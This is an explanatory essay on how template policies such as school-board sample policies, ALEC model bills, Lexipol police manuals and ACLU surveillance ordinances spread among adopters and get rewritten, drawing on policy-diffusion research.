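# How template policies spread and get edited, from school boards and statehouses to AI laws and company safety frameworks

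## What a template policy is and how it reaches an adopter

A template policy is a text that one body writes for others to adopt, whole or edited. The adopter may be a legislature, a school board, a public agency, a city or a company. Templates are common in the United States, where fifty state legislatures and thousands of school boards and local governments often need a rule on the same subject at about the same time. Many lack the staff to draft one. The three main kinds of template are the sample policy that a school board association gives or sells to its members, the model bill that a group writes for introduction in several states, and the voluntary framework that a standards agency publishes for anyone to use.

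### Who writes templates, and why

The average Illinois school board has about 175 policies in its manual, according to Small and Powell in *Policy Page*, a column from the Illinois Association of School Boards. The association revises its sample policies about three times a year. VSBA's *Development & Adoption of School Board Policies* (2024) describes how attorneys at Virginia's school boards association read new statutes, regulations and court opinions, work out which samples these affect, and send revised versions to the boards that belong to its policy service. The association does not require those boards to adopt anything, and it does not track which of them do. Duke (2025), in *Understanding Model Policies and WSSDA's New Way of Presenting Them*, tells boards in Washington State that a model policy gives them a sound legal starting point and saves them the expense of writing from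 scratch.

Other groups write for schools because they want a particular result. The National Education Association, a teachers' union, offers a *Sample School Board Policy on AI Issues* (2025) with a bracketed blank for the district's name. Fairplay, a nonprofit that wants a national pause, wrote the *Model Moratorium on Generative AI Products in School* (2026), which would keep students off nearly all such products for five years. ExcelinEd's *Guardrails for AI-Powered Educational Tools in K-12 Schools* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures to adopt.

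The best-known writer of model bills is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which conservative activists and state legislators founded in 1973. Ballotpedia's *American Legislative Exchange Council* reports that it had more than 1,000 model policies as of August 2025. Under the rules in ALEC's *Position Statements* (2013), updated in October 2026, only an elected official can propose a model. A task force then votes on it, a board of elected officials approves it, and it lapses after ten years unless the members renew it. The Center for Public Integrity, which investigated model bills with USA TODAY and the Arizona Republic, reports that companies and lobbyists have equal votes with legislators on the task forces, a fact that ALEC's account omits. Most private members pay between $12,000 and $25,000 a year and get to help draft the bills. Legislators, especially inexperienced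 ones, get finished bills and useful contacts.

Not all model bills come from industry. The most copied source in the same investigation was the Council of State Governments, a nonpartisan research body. Legislators introduced more than 4,300 bills based on its models and passed 950 of them. Between 2010 and 2018, they introduced nearly 2,900 bills based on ALEC's models and passed just over 600.

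The third kind of template comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Congress directed it in a 2020 law to produce a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI, according to NIST's roadmap for the project. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) took 18 months and drew on more than 240 organizations. An agency or company that follows it still has to turn general guidance into its own rules, and members of the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies, share ready-made policies for that purpose. NIST is now revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, so early and late adopters may work from different versions.

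### From a draft to a vote

Minnesota's model policy on AI is recent and public enough to trace from start to finish. Early in 2026, the Minnesota School Boards Association (MSBA) offered its members a new Policy 625. In its covering letter, *Model Policy on Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, MSBA told districts they could adopt, revise or delete provisions to suit local circumstances. It also announced a webinar and a companion procedures manual by the company Quantum Bridge Solutions. The policy, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is fourteen pages long, including its reference lists. It has bracketed notes to the adopter throughout, including a warning that some districts may not have enough staff for the AI committee the policy calls for.

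Centennial, officially Independent School District 12, was one of the districts that took it up. Its AI advisory group had met twice that winter, with Quantum Bridge Solutions as a partner. The slides for the school board's June 1 work session, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describe a 13-page draft from the association and the company, which the district had cut down to "high-level policy". Staff were to refine the procedures separately. The board adopted the shorter text, ISD 12's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on June 15.

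Many updates get less attention than that. *PRESS Issue Updates* (2025), the Illinois association's guide for subscribers, describes a routine in which a board's policy committee sorts each batch of changes. Substantive changes normally get a first reading at one meeting and a second reading, with a vote, at the next. Changes that only keep the district within the law or clarify existing wording can go on a consent agenda, which the board passes without discussion. The Minnesota association recommends that boards let staff correct citations without a vote, according to *Proposed Policy Revisions/Adoptions* (2026), a list dated August 10. A district that kept the sample's wording can adopt such updates almost automatically, but one that rewrote the sample has to check whether the sentence in question is still in its manual.

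A model bill needs a sponsor, a legislator who will introduce it under their own name. Michael Watson, a Mississippi state senator, described to the Center for Public Integrity's partners giving the legislature's attorneys a list of issues, telling them that other states must have "some kind of boilerplate language out there", and asking them to pull in the good pieces. The bill must then pass like any other, and about one in five bills based on ALEC models did. A state law can also become a model. ALEC's "Stand Your Ground" model, on the use of force in self-defense, was based on a law that Florida passed in 2005.

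### Why adopters follow one another

Political scientists call the spread of a policy from one adopter to others diffusion, provided that the earlier adoptions influence the later ones. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, distinguish four ways in which that influence can work. (Scholars agree most widely on learning, competition and imitation, according to Gilardi (2016); coercion is the one that some leave out.)

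- **Learning:** officials adopt a policy because it worked elsewhere, as when states picked up from one another how to insure poor children at reasonable cost.
- **Competition:** officials react to what they stand to gain or lose to a neighbor, as when states started lotteries because their residents were crossing the border to buy tickets.
- **Imitation:** officials copy another government in order to resemble it, as when a small city passes a smoking law because the big city nearby has one.
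- **Coercion:** a higher level of government forces the choice or attaches money to it, as when states raised their drinking ages under threat of losing federal highway funds.

The children's insurance and lottery examples come from Andrew Karch's 2024 digest for the Center for the Study of Federalism. Learning and imitation are the hardest pair to tell apart. In Shipan and Volden's illustration, a child who stays away from a stove after seeing someone burn a hand on it has learned, while a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did has imitated.

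Shipan and Volden tested the four mechanisms on antismoking laws in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. For learning, they measured the share of a state's population living in cities that already had the law. For competition, they divided the total population of cities within ten miles that lacked the law by the city's own population, on the theory that diners who smoke will drive to the next town. For imitation, they checked whether the nearest bigger city had acted. For coercion, they looked at state laws, especially preemption, in which state law displaces local law or federal law displaces state law. They found evidence for all four. The effect of imitation faded fastest, and larger cities were better at learning and less prone to imitate. The measure of learning is the weakest part of the study because it captures the opportunity to learn, not whether anyone studied the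 results. Shipan and Volden also concede that a neighbor's smoking ban can set off several mechanisms at once.

That study predicted that coercion would reduce adoption, because a city has little reason to pass a law that the state has already passed or forbidden. Coercion can also increase adoption. Ohio required every public school district to have an AI policy by July 1, 2026, and the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *AI in Education* (2025) supplied a model policy that districts did not have to use.

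### The adoption curve

When researchers plot the running total of adopters over time, they often get a stretched S: a few pioneers, then a rush, then a slow trickle of holdouts. Gray (1973), in *Innovation in the States*, fitted a simple equation to the spread of twelve state laws on education, welfare and civil rights:

new adoptions in a year = *b* × *A* × (*L* − *A*)

Here *A* is the share of states that already have the law, *L* is the largest share that will ever adopt it, and *b* measures how readily contact between adopters and non-adopters produces another adoption. Suppose every state is open to the law (*L* = 1) and *b* is 0.4. When 10% of states have the law, another 3.6% of all states adopt it in the next year. At 50%, another 10% adopt it, and at 90%, only 3.6% do, because few states are left to persuade.

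The equation fitted all twelve laws closely, but this is weaker evidence of influence than it appears because, as Gray acknowledged, many small, unrelated causes can also produce an S-shaped curve. A simpler equation without the contact term fitted nearly as well, and the term made a statistically significant difference for only six of the laws.

Jack Walker's landmark 1969 study, which Gray was building on, scored states on how early they adopted 88 programs. Walker found that richer states tended to go first, and saw little difference in the pattern from one subject to another. Gray found a large difference between subjects in Walker's own data. Most states joined programs under the federal Social Security Act at once, and adoptions then dropped off. An association that mails a sample policy to every member in the same week is more like a federal program than a chain of neighbors copying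 one another, so two boards can adopt identical wording without either having noticed the other.

### What adopters do to the text

An adoption curve shows how many adopters a policy has, but not how their versions differ. Karch notes that state laws on charter schools, early voting and hate crimes vary widely, although each idea spread from state to state. Researchers use the term "reinvention" for the changes adopters make to a policy's content. Most reinvention consists of five kinds of edit, shown here on an invented clause: "The [AGENCY] shall have an outside auditor review its AI systems once a year."

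| Edit | What the adopter does | The clause afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a blank | Supplies a name, date or number that the template leaves open | The Parks Department shall have an outside auditor review its AI systems once a year. |
| Adding | Puts in something the template lacks | The Parks Department shall have an outside auditor review its AI systems once a year and shall post the report online. |
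| Strengthening | Makes an existing duty stricter or easier to enforce | The Parks Department shall have an outside auditor review its AI systems every six months. |
| Weakening | Makes an existing duty looser or optional | The Parks Department may have an outside auditor review its AI systems once a year. |
| Dropping | Deletes the clause | (none) |

The weakened version changes only one of the clause's fifteen words, but replacing "shall" with "may" makes the clause optional. The original was binding, meaning it created a duty that someone could check or enforce.

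In practice, districts edit the model policy in different ways, often several at once. Owatonna Public Schools' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*, another draft of Minnesota's Policy 625, keeps the model's opening sentence and fills in the district's name. St. Cloud Area School District 742's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) keeps the number and title but has its own purpose section. Centennial's board made nearly every kind of edit in one document. It changed a "will" to "must" in the superintendent's duty to review privacy controls, and added that the person checking AI output should have enough expertise to judge it. It dropped the AI committee and a student's right to ask for a review of an important decision that AI had influenced. The model policy also listed eight terms for every contract with an AI vendor, including a ban on training models with student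 data. Centennial instead asks for a "standard data sharing agreement", which may or may not contain that ban. The district still promises to tell parents about changes to an "AI Use Plan" that no clause now creates, and it still defines voice cloning although it removed the prohibition on it.

### Convergence in wording, in duties and in practice

Convergence means that policies become more alike over time. This can happen without diffusion, because states may respond separately to the same problem. A policy can also spread widely while its versions become less alike.

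Adopters can also converge in wording, duties or practice without converging in all three. Two cities that copy the audit clause word for word have converged in wording. Researchers can use computers to detect this shared wording, which is called text reuse. If one city writes "shall have an outside auditor review" and the other "must commission an independent annual audit", their wording differs but they have converged in duties. They have converged in practice only if both actually hire the auditor. If a city has the clause but no audit ever takes place, the gap between its policy and what it does is called decoupling. Finding it takes evidence from outside the text, such as contracts, audit reports or interviews.

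The same distinctions apply to two newer kinds of document, frontier AI laws and company safety frameworks. A frontier AI law requires developers of the most capable AI models to guard against catastrophic harm, and one state's bill can serve as the template for another's. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do about them. The company writes it for its own use, but competitors can borrow from it, and lawmakers can turn some of its promises into legal duties.

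## The view that templates make institutions alike

A board that adopts its association's sample policy usually does so to fix something, such as an outdated rule or a gap a lawyer pointed out. When hundreds of boards do this, they end up with much the same manual, though none set out to resemble the others. The classic explanation comes from the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell. In *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000), they argued that once organizations form a "field", meaning they deal with the same regulators, suppliers and professions, people who rationally try to change their own organization make it more like the rest. They called this process isomorphism.

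Max Weber used the "iron cage" as an image for bureaucracy, which he thought was so efficient that nobody would be able to escape it, according to *Institutional Isomorphism*, the Talking About Organizations podcast's introduction to the article. DiMaggio and Powell thought that bureaucracy had already arrived, and that the pressure to conform now came from the state and the professions, not from the market. Their theory therefore applies well to school boards and police departments, which have few competitors.

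### Three routes to the same text

Legal pressure, which DiMaggio and Powell called coercive, comes from bodies that an organization depends on for money or permission. Suppose a state orders every district to have a policy on some subject by a certain date. The order may specify little about the content, but each district needs a text quickly, and the cheapest one already checked by a lawyer is the template. Districts that would have written different policies, or none, file the same one. Ohio's deadline for school AI policies created this kind of pressure.

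Professional norms can make institutions alike even when there is no penalty for being different. People who run similar organizations have similar training, read the same newsletters, attend the same conferences and take jobs at one another's organizations. They share an idea of what a proper policy looks like before anyone starts drafting, and their associations put that idea in writing when they publish samples. A superintendent who arrives from another district may see a missing policy as an oversight, even if the new district has never needed it.

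The third route is imitation under uncertainty. When officials cannot tell which policy works, or disagree about what it is for, copying a respected organization takes little effort and is easy to defend, because if the policy fails, they can say they did what everyone else was doing. When a template is available, they all copy the same source, so they lose the local differences that might have survived if each had copied a different neighbor.

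Shipan and Volden's list of diffusion mechanisms also includes coercion and imitation. DiMaggio and Powell leave out learning because they expected organizations to grow alike even without evidence that the shared practice made them work better. Their theory is easy to apply after the fact, since almost any resemblance can be attributed to one of the three pressures. It is more useful for its prediction that resemblance should be strongest when organizations depend on a central source of resources, when their goals are vague or their methods uncertain, and when their staff are highly professionalized.

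### The argument from capacity

A simpler argument for the same conclusion is that many adopters use a finished text because they lack the time and expertise to write their own law or policy manual. Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, tested this on ALEC's model bills. For $50 a year in dues, ALEC gave legislators the ideas, research, expert witnesses and legal wording that a bill needs, which made a pro-business bill easier to produce than any other kind. On this account, ALEC helped legislators who already agreed with it and did not have to buy votes or change minds.

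The main evidence is an internal ALEC scorecard from 1995 that lists 231 enactments of its model bills. Hertel-Fernandez compared 49 states, leaving out Kentucky because its legislature was not in session. A survey from the same year measured how much time legislators spent on policy work, such as developing bills, and on other work, such as campaigning and helping constituents. The statistical model predicted about 14 ALEC enactments in the state where legislators spent the smallest share of their time on policy, and about two in the state where they spent the largest. Ideology also mattered, and the model predicted eight enactments for the most conservative state government and three for the most liberal.

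Hertel-Fernandez then studied 1,236 individual legislators in ten states, using committee leadership posts as a measure of access to staff and expertise. ALEC models accounted for a predicted 17% of the bills sponsored by legislators with no such post and 7% of the bills sponsored by those with three or more. Among the most conservative legislators, the predicted gap was wider, at 35% against 10%. Hertel-Fernandez concludes that conservatism magnifies the effect of limited access to staff and expertise. This is the weakest-supported of the findings, because the term that tests it was not statistically significant in either set of regressions. The wider gap may partly reflect the form of the equations.

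Legislators described the same problem. Gene Whisnant, an Oregon representative, had a staff of two: a spouse who worked half-time and an aide who came in three days a week when the legislature was out of session. Patrick Hope, who co-chaired the Virginia Progressive Caucus, had seen even fellow progressives introduce ALEC bills. He said "we don't know what we don't know" and blamed the lack of staff.

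The study shows a correlation in a single year, and ALEC compiled the scorecard itself, although Hertel-Fernandez matched nearly all the listed bills in ten states to real laws. There is also a contrary result. Jansa and Garrett (2015), in *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues*, report that the political scientist Mary Kroeger found legislators with *more* experience and resources likelier to introduce ALEC bills. The two findings may be measuring different things. An experienced legislator who sponsors many bills can introduce more ALEC models than a newcomer while relying on them less. The 1995 scorecard also shows how far introducing a bill is from passing it: California and New York, which have professional legislatures, were among the states with the most ALEC introductions and among those with the fewest enactments. (Illinois was high on both lists.)

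### Lexipol and the police manual

Policing is a starker case because a single company writes the rules for thousands of departments. Lexipol, founded in 2003, sells policy manuals, updates and short daily training exercises. It grew from serving 40 agencies in California to 3,000 public safety agencies in 35 states by 2017, according to Eagly and Schwartz's *Lexipol: The Privatization of Police Policymaking* (2018). Their *Lexipol's Fight Against Police Reform* (2022) gives a figure of more than 3,500. In *Empowering First Responders & Government Leaders*, the company now claims over 10,000 customers, but that count covers all its products and includes local governments.

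For the first study, Eagly and Schwartz sent public records requests to the 200 largest police and sheriff's departments in California. Of these, 174 subscribed to Lexipol's services, and all but eight of those had adopted its manual. In line with the capacity argument, 95% of agencies with fewer than 100 officers subscribed, compared with 20% of those with 1,000 or more. Price helps explain the difference. Lexipol charged the sheriff of Calaveras County, who had fifty deputies, $8,600 for the first year. In its sales pitch to Long Beach, the company said that keeping a manual current could take 50% to 80% of the time of an officer costing more than $100,000 a year.

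Larger departments can manage without the company. The City of Austin's police oversight office surveyed other departments, including Portland's, and concluded that they appeared able to write comprehensive policies and keep up with the law without a vendor.

Because so many departments start from one text, whatever it omits is likely to be missing from all of them unless someone adds it. Eagly and Schwartz's 2022 study lists what Lexipol's national policy on the use of force leaves out:

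- a requirement to try to calm a situation before using force;
- a continuum, which tells officers to use the least force that the circumstances allow;
- flat bans on chokeholds and on shooting at moving vehicles.

The policy instead stays close to *Graham v. Connor*, a 1989 Supreme Court decision that requires force to be "objectively reasonable" in the circumstances the officer knew about. It also avoids the word "shall". Bruce Praet, the lawyer and former police officer who co-founded Lexipol, called this one of the company's "secret sauces". He reasons that a plaintiff's lawyer can use a "shall" to prove that an officer broke the department's own rules. A company that sells protection from lawsuits therefore has a reason to write few binding clauses, and departments that adopt its policies end up with few of them.

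State law can add a duty that a template lacks. California banned the carotid restraint, a type of neck hold, and Lexipol's California manual includes the ban. But the company also influences how departments understand a new law. After California limited deadly force in 2019 to cases where it is "necessary", Praet told subscribers that the standard was exactly what it had been for decades. That contradicted the legislature's stated intent, and a district attorney who would be judging such cases called the changes "meaningful".

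Eagly and Schwartz did not measure how much departments edit the text, but they give several reasons to expect little editing. The California manuals they reviewed shared nearly identical formats, with the same policy numbers and titles. Lexipol provides little explanation of its drafting choices, so departments have trouble judging which ones to change. Its training exercises follow the standard text. The strongest reason is that accepting an update to a section erases any local changes to it. A 2017 notice to subscribers, *California LE Policy Manual Updates*, urged them to adopt the changes promptly, though it also told them to check the content against their own needs.

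Other evidence points to more editing. The City of Orange told Eagly and Schwartz that it had revised many of its policies without Lexipol's help and left the company's stamp on them to avoid a fight over copyright, so a stamped page may contain local wording. Lexipol also sells help with customizing, and *Policy Management for Public Safety Professionals* lists packages that cover up to five policies, up to 50, or the whole manual. When Lexipol checked its California text against 1,371 national accreditation standards and sub-standards, it found that 680 were covered and another 462 needed additional procedures. Two departments with the same policies could still give their officers quite different instructions. Researchers could settle much of this by comparing the manuals, since EFF, a digital rights group, has released links to 458 of them from California agencies.

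Force policies in the largest US cities have partly converged. *Police Use of Force Policies Across America* (2025) compared 22 aspects of force policy in the 100 largest cities, using rules collected through 2023. Most departments had come to ban chokeholds and to require officers to step in when a colleague uses excessive force, but they remained deeply divided on when and how officers may use force at all. Big departments are the least likely to buy Lexipol's manual, at least in California, so a shared template is probably not the main cause of the agreement. It followed the murder of George Floyd in 2020 and a wave of state policing laws, which looks more like the legal pressure DiMaggio and Powell described.

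### Those who welcome sameness and those who fear it

Some template writers aim for uniformity. The Uniform Law Commission, whose members are lawyers appointed by the states, has drafted laws since 1892 for every state to pass in the same form. It co-wrote the best-known example, the Uniform Commercial Code, which lets a seller in one state and a buyer in another work from largely the same rules. Some laws are of little use unless other states pass matching versions. Legislators told reporters working with the Center for Public Integrity that a model law to help doctors practice across state lines does nothing for them if only one state passes it.

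Firms that operate in many places have an interest in a single rule, but they also care what it requires. When cities began to require paid sick leave, the National Restaurant Association worked with ALEC to distribute a model bill that would preempt those requirements, as Hertel-Fernandez recounts. The bill would have made the rule uniform within a state by preventing any city from imposing the duty. Praet makes a similar case for police departments, asking what would happen if each of the country's 18,000 agencies wrote its own standard for force. In The Appeal, a criminal justice publication, Praet argued that agencies should not be more restrictive than the Supreme Court requires. Many policing experts reply that a court decision sets the minimum, and that a department can reasonably ask more of its officers. Both sides could accept a common rule, but they disagree about whether it should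 be set at the legal minimum or above it.

Legislators who copy bills have a more practical defense. Reporters interviewed 44 sponsors of model bills for the Center for Public Integrity's investigation, and most were open about where the text came from. James Sanders, a Democratic state senator in New York, said, "We should not spend all of our time creating the wheel". Others pointed out that interest groups have time to study a proposal's effects and legislators do not. Some said they had tailored the bill to their state, but the reporters found mostly minor differences in wording.

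Critics worry most that voters, and sometimes even sponsors, do not know who wrote the law. A quarter of the 44 legislators could not recall where the idea had come from, and several more had not realized that an interest group wrote the bill they signed. Tommy Thompson, a Wisconsin legislator who later became governor, fondly remembered that he would bring home ideas from ALEC meetings, "disguise them a little bit, and declare that 'It's mine.'" Eagly and Schwartz have the same concern about Lexipol, which does not disclose who drafts its policies or what evidence the drafters use. Lexipol also claims copyright over versions that departments have amended, and other agencies must pay to borrow from them, which makes it harder for departments to pass on a good local improvement.

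Jansa and Garrett worry that templates make it harder for states to learn from one another. Americans often describe the states as "laboratories of democracy", which try different policies and learn from the results, but if all fifty try the same policy, there are no different results to compare. Jansa and Garrett compared the wording of state laws on two subjects, limits on insurance coverage for abortion and the use of force in self-defense. On both, the interest group that wrote the model was the most central source in the network, ahead of any state. This objection applies to a well-written, fully disclosed template as much as to a secret one, but it is weaker where a law's whole benefit comes from being the same everywhere.

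### What the view predicts

If templates make institutions alike, much of each adopted text should consist of long passages copied from the template. Copying should be heaviest among adopters with few resources, such as part-time legislatures, small school districts and police departments with a few dozen officers. In work on 12 issues, Jansa and Garrett report that state laws were more similar to one another when a model bill was available, which is consistent with this view.

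An adopter without the staff to rewrite a template will probably not have the staff to review its updates either. If the capacity argument is right, then, small adopters should stay close to the source as it changes, while larger ones drift away. A small district that rewrites its sample as freely as a large one would be evidence against the argument, as would a well-staffed legislature that copies as much as a part-time one.

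## The view that adopters rewrite what they receive

A legislature can keep nearly every word of a template and still delete the section that makes the rest enforceable. Political scientists who read laws clause by clause therefore put little weight on a shared title or a long copied passage. They compare what each law requires, who must comply, and what happens to those who don't. In their view, local politics decides the duties a law imposes, even when its subject and much of its wording come from the template.

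### From bus routes to living wills

The term "reinvention" originated outside the study of legislatures. Rice and Rogers (1980), in *Re-invention in the innovation process*, studied Dial-A-Ride, a service in which small buses on flexible routes carried passengers to the regular bus lines. They sorted the influences on adopters' changes by intention and by source. Changes to templates can also be intended or unintended. Centennial's school board presumably meant to drop the AI committee from Minnesota's model policy, but the promise about an "AI Use Plan" that remains in the board's version looks like an oversight.

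Clark's *Policy Diffusion and Program Scope* (1985) and Glick and Hays's *Innovation and Reinvention in State Policymaking* (1991) applied the idea to state law. Glick and Hays tracked living will laws, which let people refuse life-prolonging treatment in advance. This early work led to the claim that later adopters go further than the first ones.

The claim is plausible because the first state to legislate on a controversial subject has to accept whatever bill can pass. California's legislature defeated a living will bill in 1974 and passed the country's first such law in 1976, months after a court ruled on whether Karen Ann Quinlan's life support could end, according to *Morality and Mortality*, a dissertation on the subject. A state that acts ten years later can see which clauses caused problems and which fears were unfounded.

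But late adopters are often late because they did not much want the policy, and a reluctant legislature may pass a weak version just to settle the issue. Pioneers also amend their laws. Suppose a state passes a law with four safeguards in 1976 and adds four more in 1985, and its neighbor passes its first law, with six safeguards, in 1986. The neighbor's law has more safeguards than the pioneer's original law but fewer than the amended one. A researcher who records only each state's first version will miss that the pioneer still has more.

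### Scoring the content of a law

To test the claim, researchers need a way to compare the contents of laws. In *Legislating Morality in the American States*, Mooney and Lee (1995) did this for state abortion reforms from 1966 to 1972, just before *Roe v. Wade*. They built a Guttman scale, which orders provisions so that a law with a later provision should also have all the earlier ones. A simple scale might start with abortion to save the woman's life, then add abortion after rape, and end with abortion on request. A single score shows how permissive each law is if real laws fit the order, but otherwise two laws with the same score can have quite different contents.

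Mooney and Lee asked whether a moral controversy spreads differently from an economic policy. They concluded that the politics are similar, but that the type of policy can affect adoption and reinvention differently. Knowing why a state adopted a law may therefore be little help in predicting what the law contains.

Hays (1996), in *Influences on Reinvention during the Diffusion of Innovations*, compared the provisions of state laws on child abuse reporting, compensation for crime victims and public funding of election campaigns. Controversy, learning from other states, and each state's own politics and circumstances all affected how states changed a policy as it spread. That counts against any general rule that later adopters go further. The influence of controversy makes sense for these subjects, because few people lobby against compensating crime victims, while legislators who vote on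 public campaign funding are also voting on how much money their future opponents will have.

Amending a policy is a separate decision from adopting it. Karch and Cravens (2014) found that states adopted "three strikes" laws, which impose long sentences on repeat offenders, for different reasons than they later amended them. Carley, Nicholson-Crotty and Miller (2016), in *Adoption, reinvention and amendment of renewable portfolio standards in the American states*, studied rules that require utilities to get a set share of their electricity from renewable sources. They expected states to follow their neighbors in adopting a standard, to follow ideologically similar states in designing it, and to amend it for reasons of their own. Their data for 1996 to 2009 suggested that states do emulate their peers in adoption and design, and that conditions inside the state affect amendment more than outside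 influence does.

Renewable standards are also the clearest case of states strengthening a policy over time. State legislatures changed their standards and voluntary goals more than 207 times between 1995 and 2014, according to the dissertation *Policy innovation and change*. Most of the changes were small or raised the requirement, and far fewer weakened it significantly. This is good evidence that legislatures tend to tighten their own standards, but weaker evidence that late adopters start with tougher ones.

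The standards varied widely in how much they required. Berry, Laird and Stefes (2015), in *Driving Energy*, measured how much more renewable electricity each state would need to meet its target, excluding hydroelectric power. The average was 12.5 percentage points. Connecticut's 2007 target required an increase of 24.8 points, the largest of any state, while Massachusetts in 2002 and Minnesota in 2009 set targets they had already met. A researcher counting adoptions would record all three as the same event. Connecticut set its target between the other two, so a law's date is a poor guide to how much it requires.

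### Why variants come in families

States choose which other states to follow when they adopt and edit policies, and their choices have changed. In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, DellaVigna and Kim (2025) studied 602 policies that states adopted between the 1950s and 2020, drawn from a database of more than 700 state policies and from others that economists had studied. For each state that did not yet have a policy, they measured whether the states most like it had adopted the policy more often than chance would predict. They judged similarity separately by location, by demographics and economy, by presidential voting and by party control of state government.

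The measure runs from −1 to +1. Suppose 16 states have a law. If five of them are among the 15 states nearest to yours, the measure for location is 0.01, because about five would be there by chance. If ten of them are among those 15, the measure is 0.998. DellaVigna and Kim then estimated how well each measure predicted adoption, using a model of the odds that a state adopts a law in a given year.

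| Similarity to earlier adopters | Coefficient, 1970s | Coefficient, 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Presidential vote | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Party control, where one party runs the state | no consistent effect before 2000 | 0.64 |

A coefficient of 0.64 means that moving from 0 to +1 on the measure multiplies the odds of adoption by about 1.9. Location matters about as much as before, but party now matters more. DellaVigna and Kim simulated the spread of an imaginary policy introduced by California in 2000. It spread mainly through the West with the 1990s coefficients, but with the 2010s coefficients it spread to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast and was less likely to reach Utah and Arizona.

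DellaVigna and Kim stress that most of these results are correlations. Two states under the same party may pass the same laws because their voters want the same things. But controlling for voters' policy views hardly reduced the effect of party control. When one party took over a state government that had been divided, the state became more likely to pass laws that fitted the party's politics and no more likely to pass bipartisan ones, a pattern that appeared only in the last two decades. For example, Republican states held back from expanding Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, even though the federal government paid at least 90% of the cost and these states had more residents who stood to benefit. When Medicaid began in the 1960s, a state's politics did not predict how soon it joined.

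Policies now spread faster too. A larger share of laws reaches between 11 and 20 states within ten years, but the share that gets past 20 has not changed. Laws that spread quickly through one party's states and then stop would produce this pattern.

DellaVigna and Kim recorded whether each state adopted a policy but did not have the text, so they cannot show how the versions differed. Their results suggest how families of variants could form, if states borrow a law's design from their peers as Carley and colleagues found. When one state edited a law, states under the same party would start from a draft that included the edit, while states under the other party would start from a different draft or do nothing. Each state would then amend its own law for local reasons, so even closely related laws would diverge. Software can identify the families by finding wording that bills share. State AI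 bills have also split into variants.

### What cities did with the ACLU's surveillance ordinance

Local laws on police surveillance show how adopters rewrite a template, because many of them descend from the same one and several lawyers have compared them with it. The template is the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU)'s *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2024), the latest in a series of ACLU models. Under it, a city agency must publish an impact report and a use policy, and get the council's approval, before it acquires or uses a new surveillance tool such as a drone or a license plate reader. The agency must also report every year on each tool it uses.

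The section on remedies is the strictest part. Any person may sue over any violation and can ask a court to order the city to comply or to throw out evidence. The city must pay the legal fees of anyone who wins such a suit. Knowingly breaking the law is a misdemeanor and can bring a fine of up to $2,500 per violation. EFF, which supports such laws, argues that officials rarely have the resources or the will to police their colleagues, and that residents can enforce the law only if they can afford a lawyer.

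The template has also changed. The version that the ACLU of Northern California (2014) published required the council to release the two documents at least 30 days before the hearing. The 2024 version shortens this to 21 days, but it adds to the approval standard a requirement that the council reject tools that would have a disparate impact on any community. A city that copied an earlier version can therefore appear to have edited the template.

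Almost all the laws kept the duties to seek approval and to report. Fidler (2020), in *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws*, found that all 14 laws required annual reports and all but one required approval by a council or similar body. Fidler called this result surprisingly good news. Only eight laws gave residents some limited right to sue, which was often among the most contested clauses, according to council minutes. DeGroff and Cahn (2021), in *New CCOPS on the Beat*, found such a right in ten of 15 laws, but residents typically had to notify the city first and give it time to fix the problem, so a city that broke the law could often avoid a suit by complying after it was notified.

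Rebecca Williams, who compared 16 laws in the Belfer Center's *Everything Local Surveillance Laws Are Missing In One Post* (2021), also found ten that let residents sue, with very different remedies. None of the 16 kept all of the ACLU's language on disparate impact, and three did not mention discrimination at all. Only two let a court exclude evidence that the police had obtained in violation of the law. (NACDL's *Garbage in, gospel out*, from an association of criminal defense lawyers, puts that number at three.)

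The laws of eight cities, as these lawyers read them in 2020 and 2021, show how little the pieces travel together:

| City | Approval before use | Right to sue | Secrecy agreements with vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | Yes | Yes, with damages and legal fees | Banned |
| Berkeley | Yes | Yes, with damages capped at $15,000 | Must be public |
| Seattle | Yes | Yes, but only for a court order | Must be public |
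| San Francisco | Yes | Yes, with legal fees | No ban |
| Palo Alto | Yes | Ruled out | No ban |
| Yellow Springs, Ohio | Yes | No | Banned |
| Madison | Yes | No | No ban |
| New York | No | No | No ban |

Oakland and Berkeley let residents claim damages, which the 2024 template does not offer. Oakland's council went further in December 2020 and banned the police from using biometric surveillance and predictive policing. Seattle kept the right to sue, but not for money. DeGroff and Cahn disagree with Fidler about Seattle's clause on secrecy agreements. They list the city as banning the agreements, while Fidler says it only requires that they be published.

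The argument from capacity fits these cases poorly, because it implies that a place as small as Yellow Springs would adopt the template nearly whole. Yellow Springs dropped the right to sue and kept a ban on vendor secrecy that San Francisco, with far more lawyers, left out. New York's version differs most from the template, partly because its council can require the police to report on their tools but has no power to approve them.

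The latest adopters on DeGroff and Cahn's list were the weakest on enforcement. Ten of the 13 laws from before 2020 let residents sue, but the two from 2020, Madison's and New York's, do not. Two laws are too few to show a trend, and New Orleans does not fit the pattern neatly. A bill there would have required approval and reports for all surveillance technology. In December 2020 the council cut those requirements but banned several tools outright, including facial recognition and predictive policing. The law is weaker by the template's standard, but it gave residents worried about facial recognition more than approval and reporting would have.

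Bans on facial recognition became stricter in some ways and looser in others as they spread. San Francisco passed the first in 2019. Boston's ban, passed a year later, added a right to sue and a rule against using evidence obtained in violation of the ban, but it also let police use information that others had obtained with the technology, so the two laws could not be ranked on a Guttman scale.

### San Francisco's second thoughts

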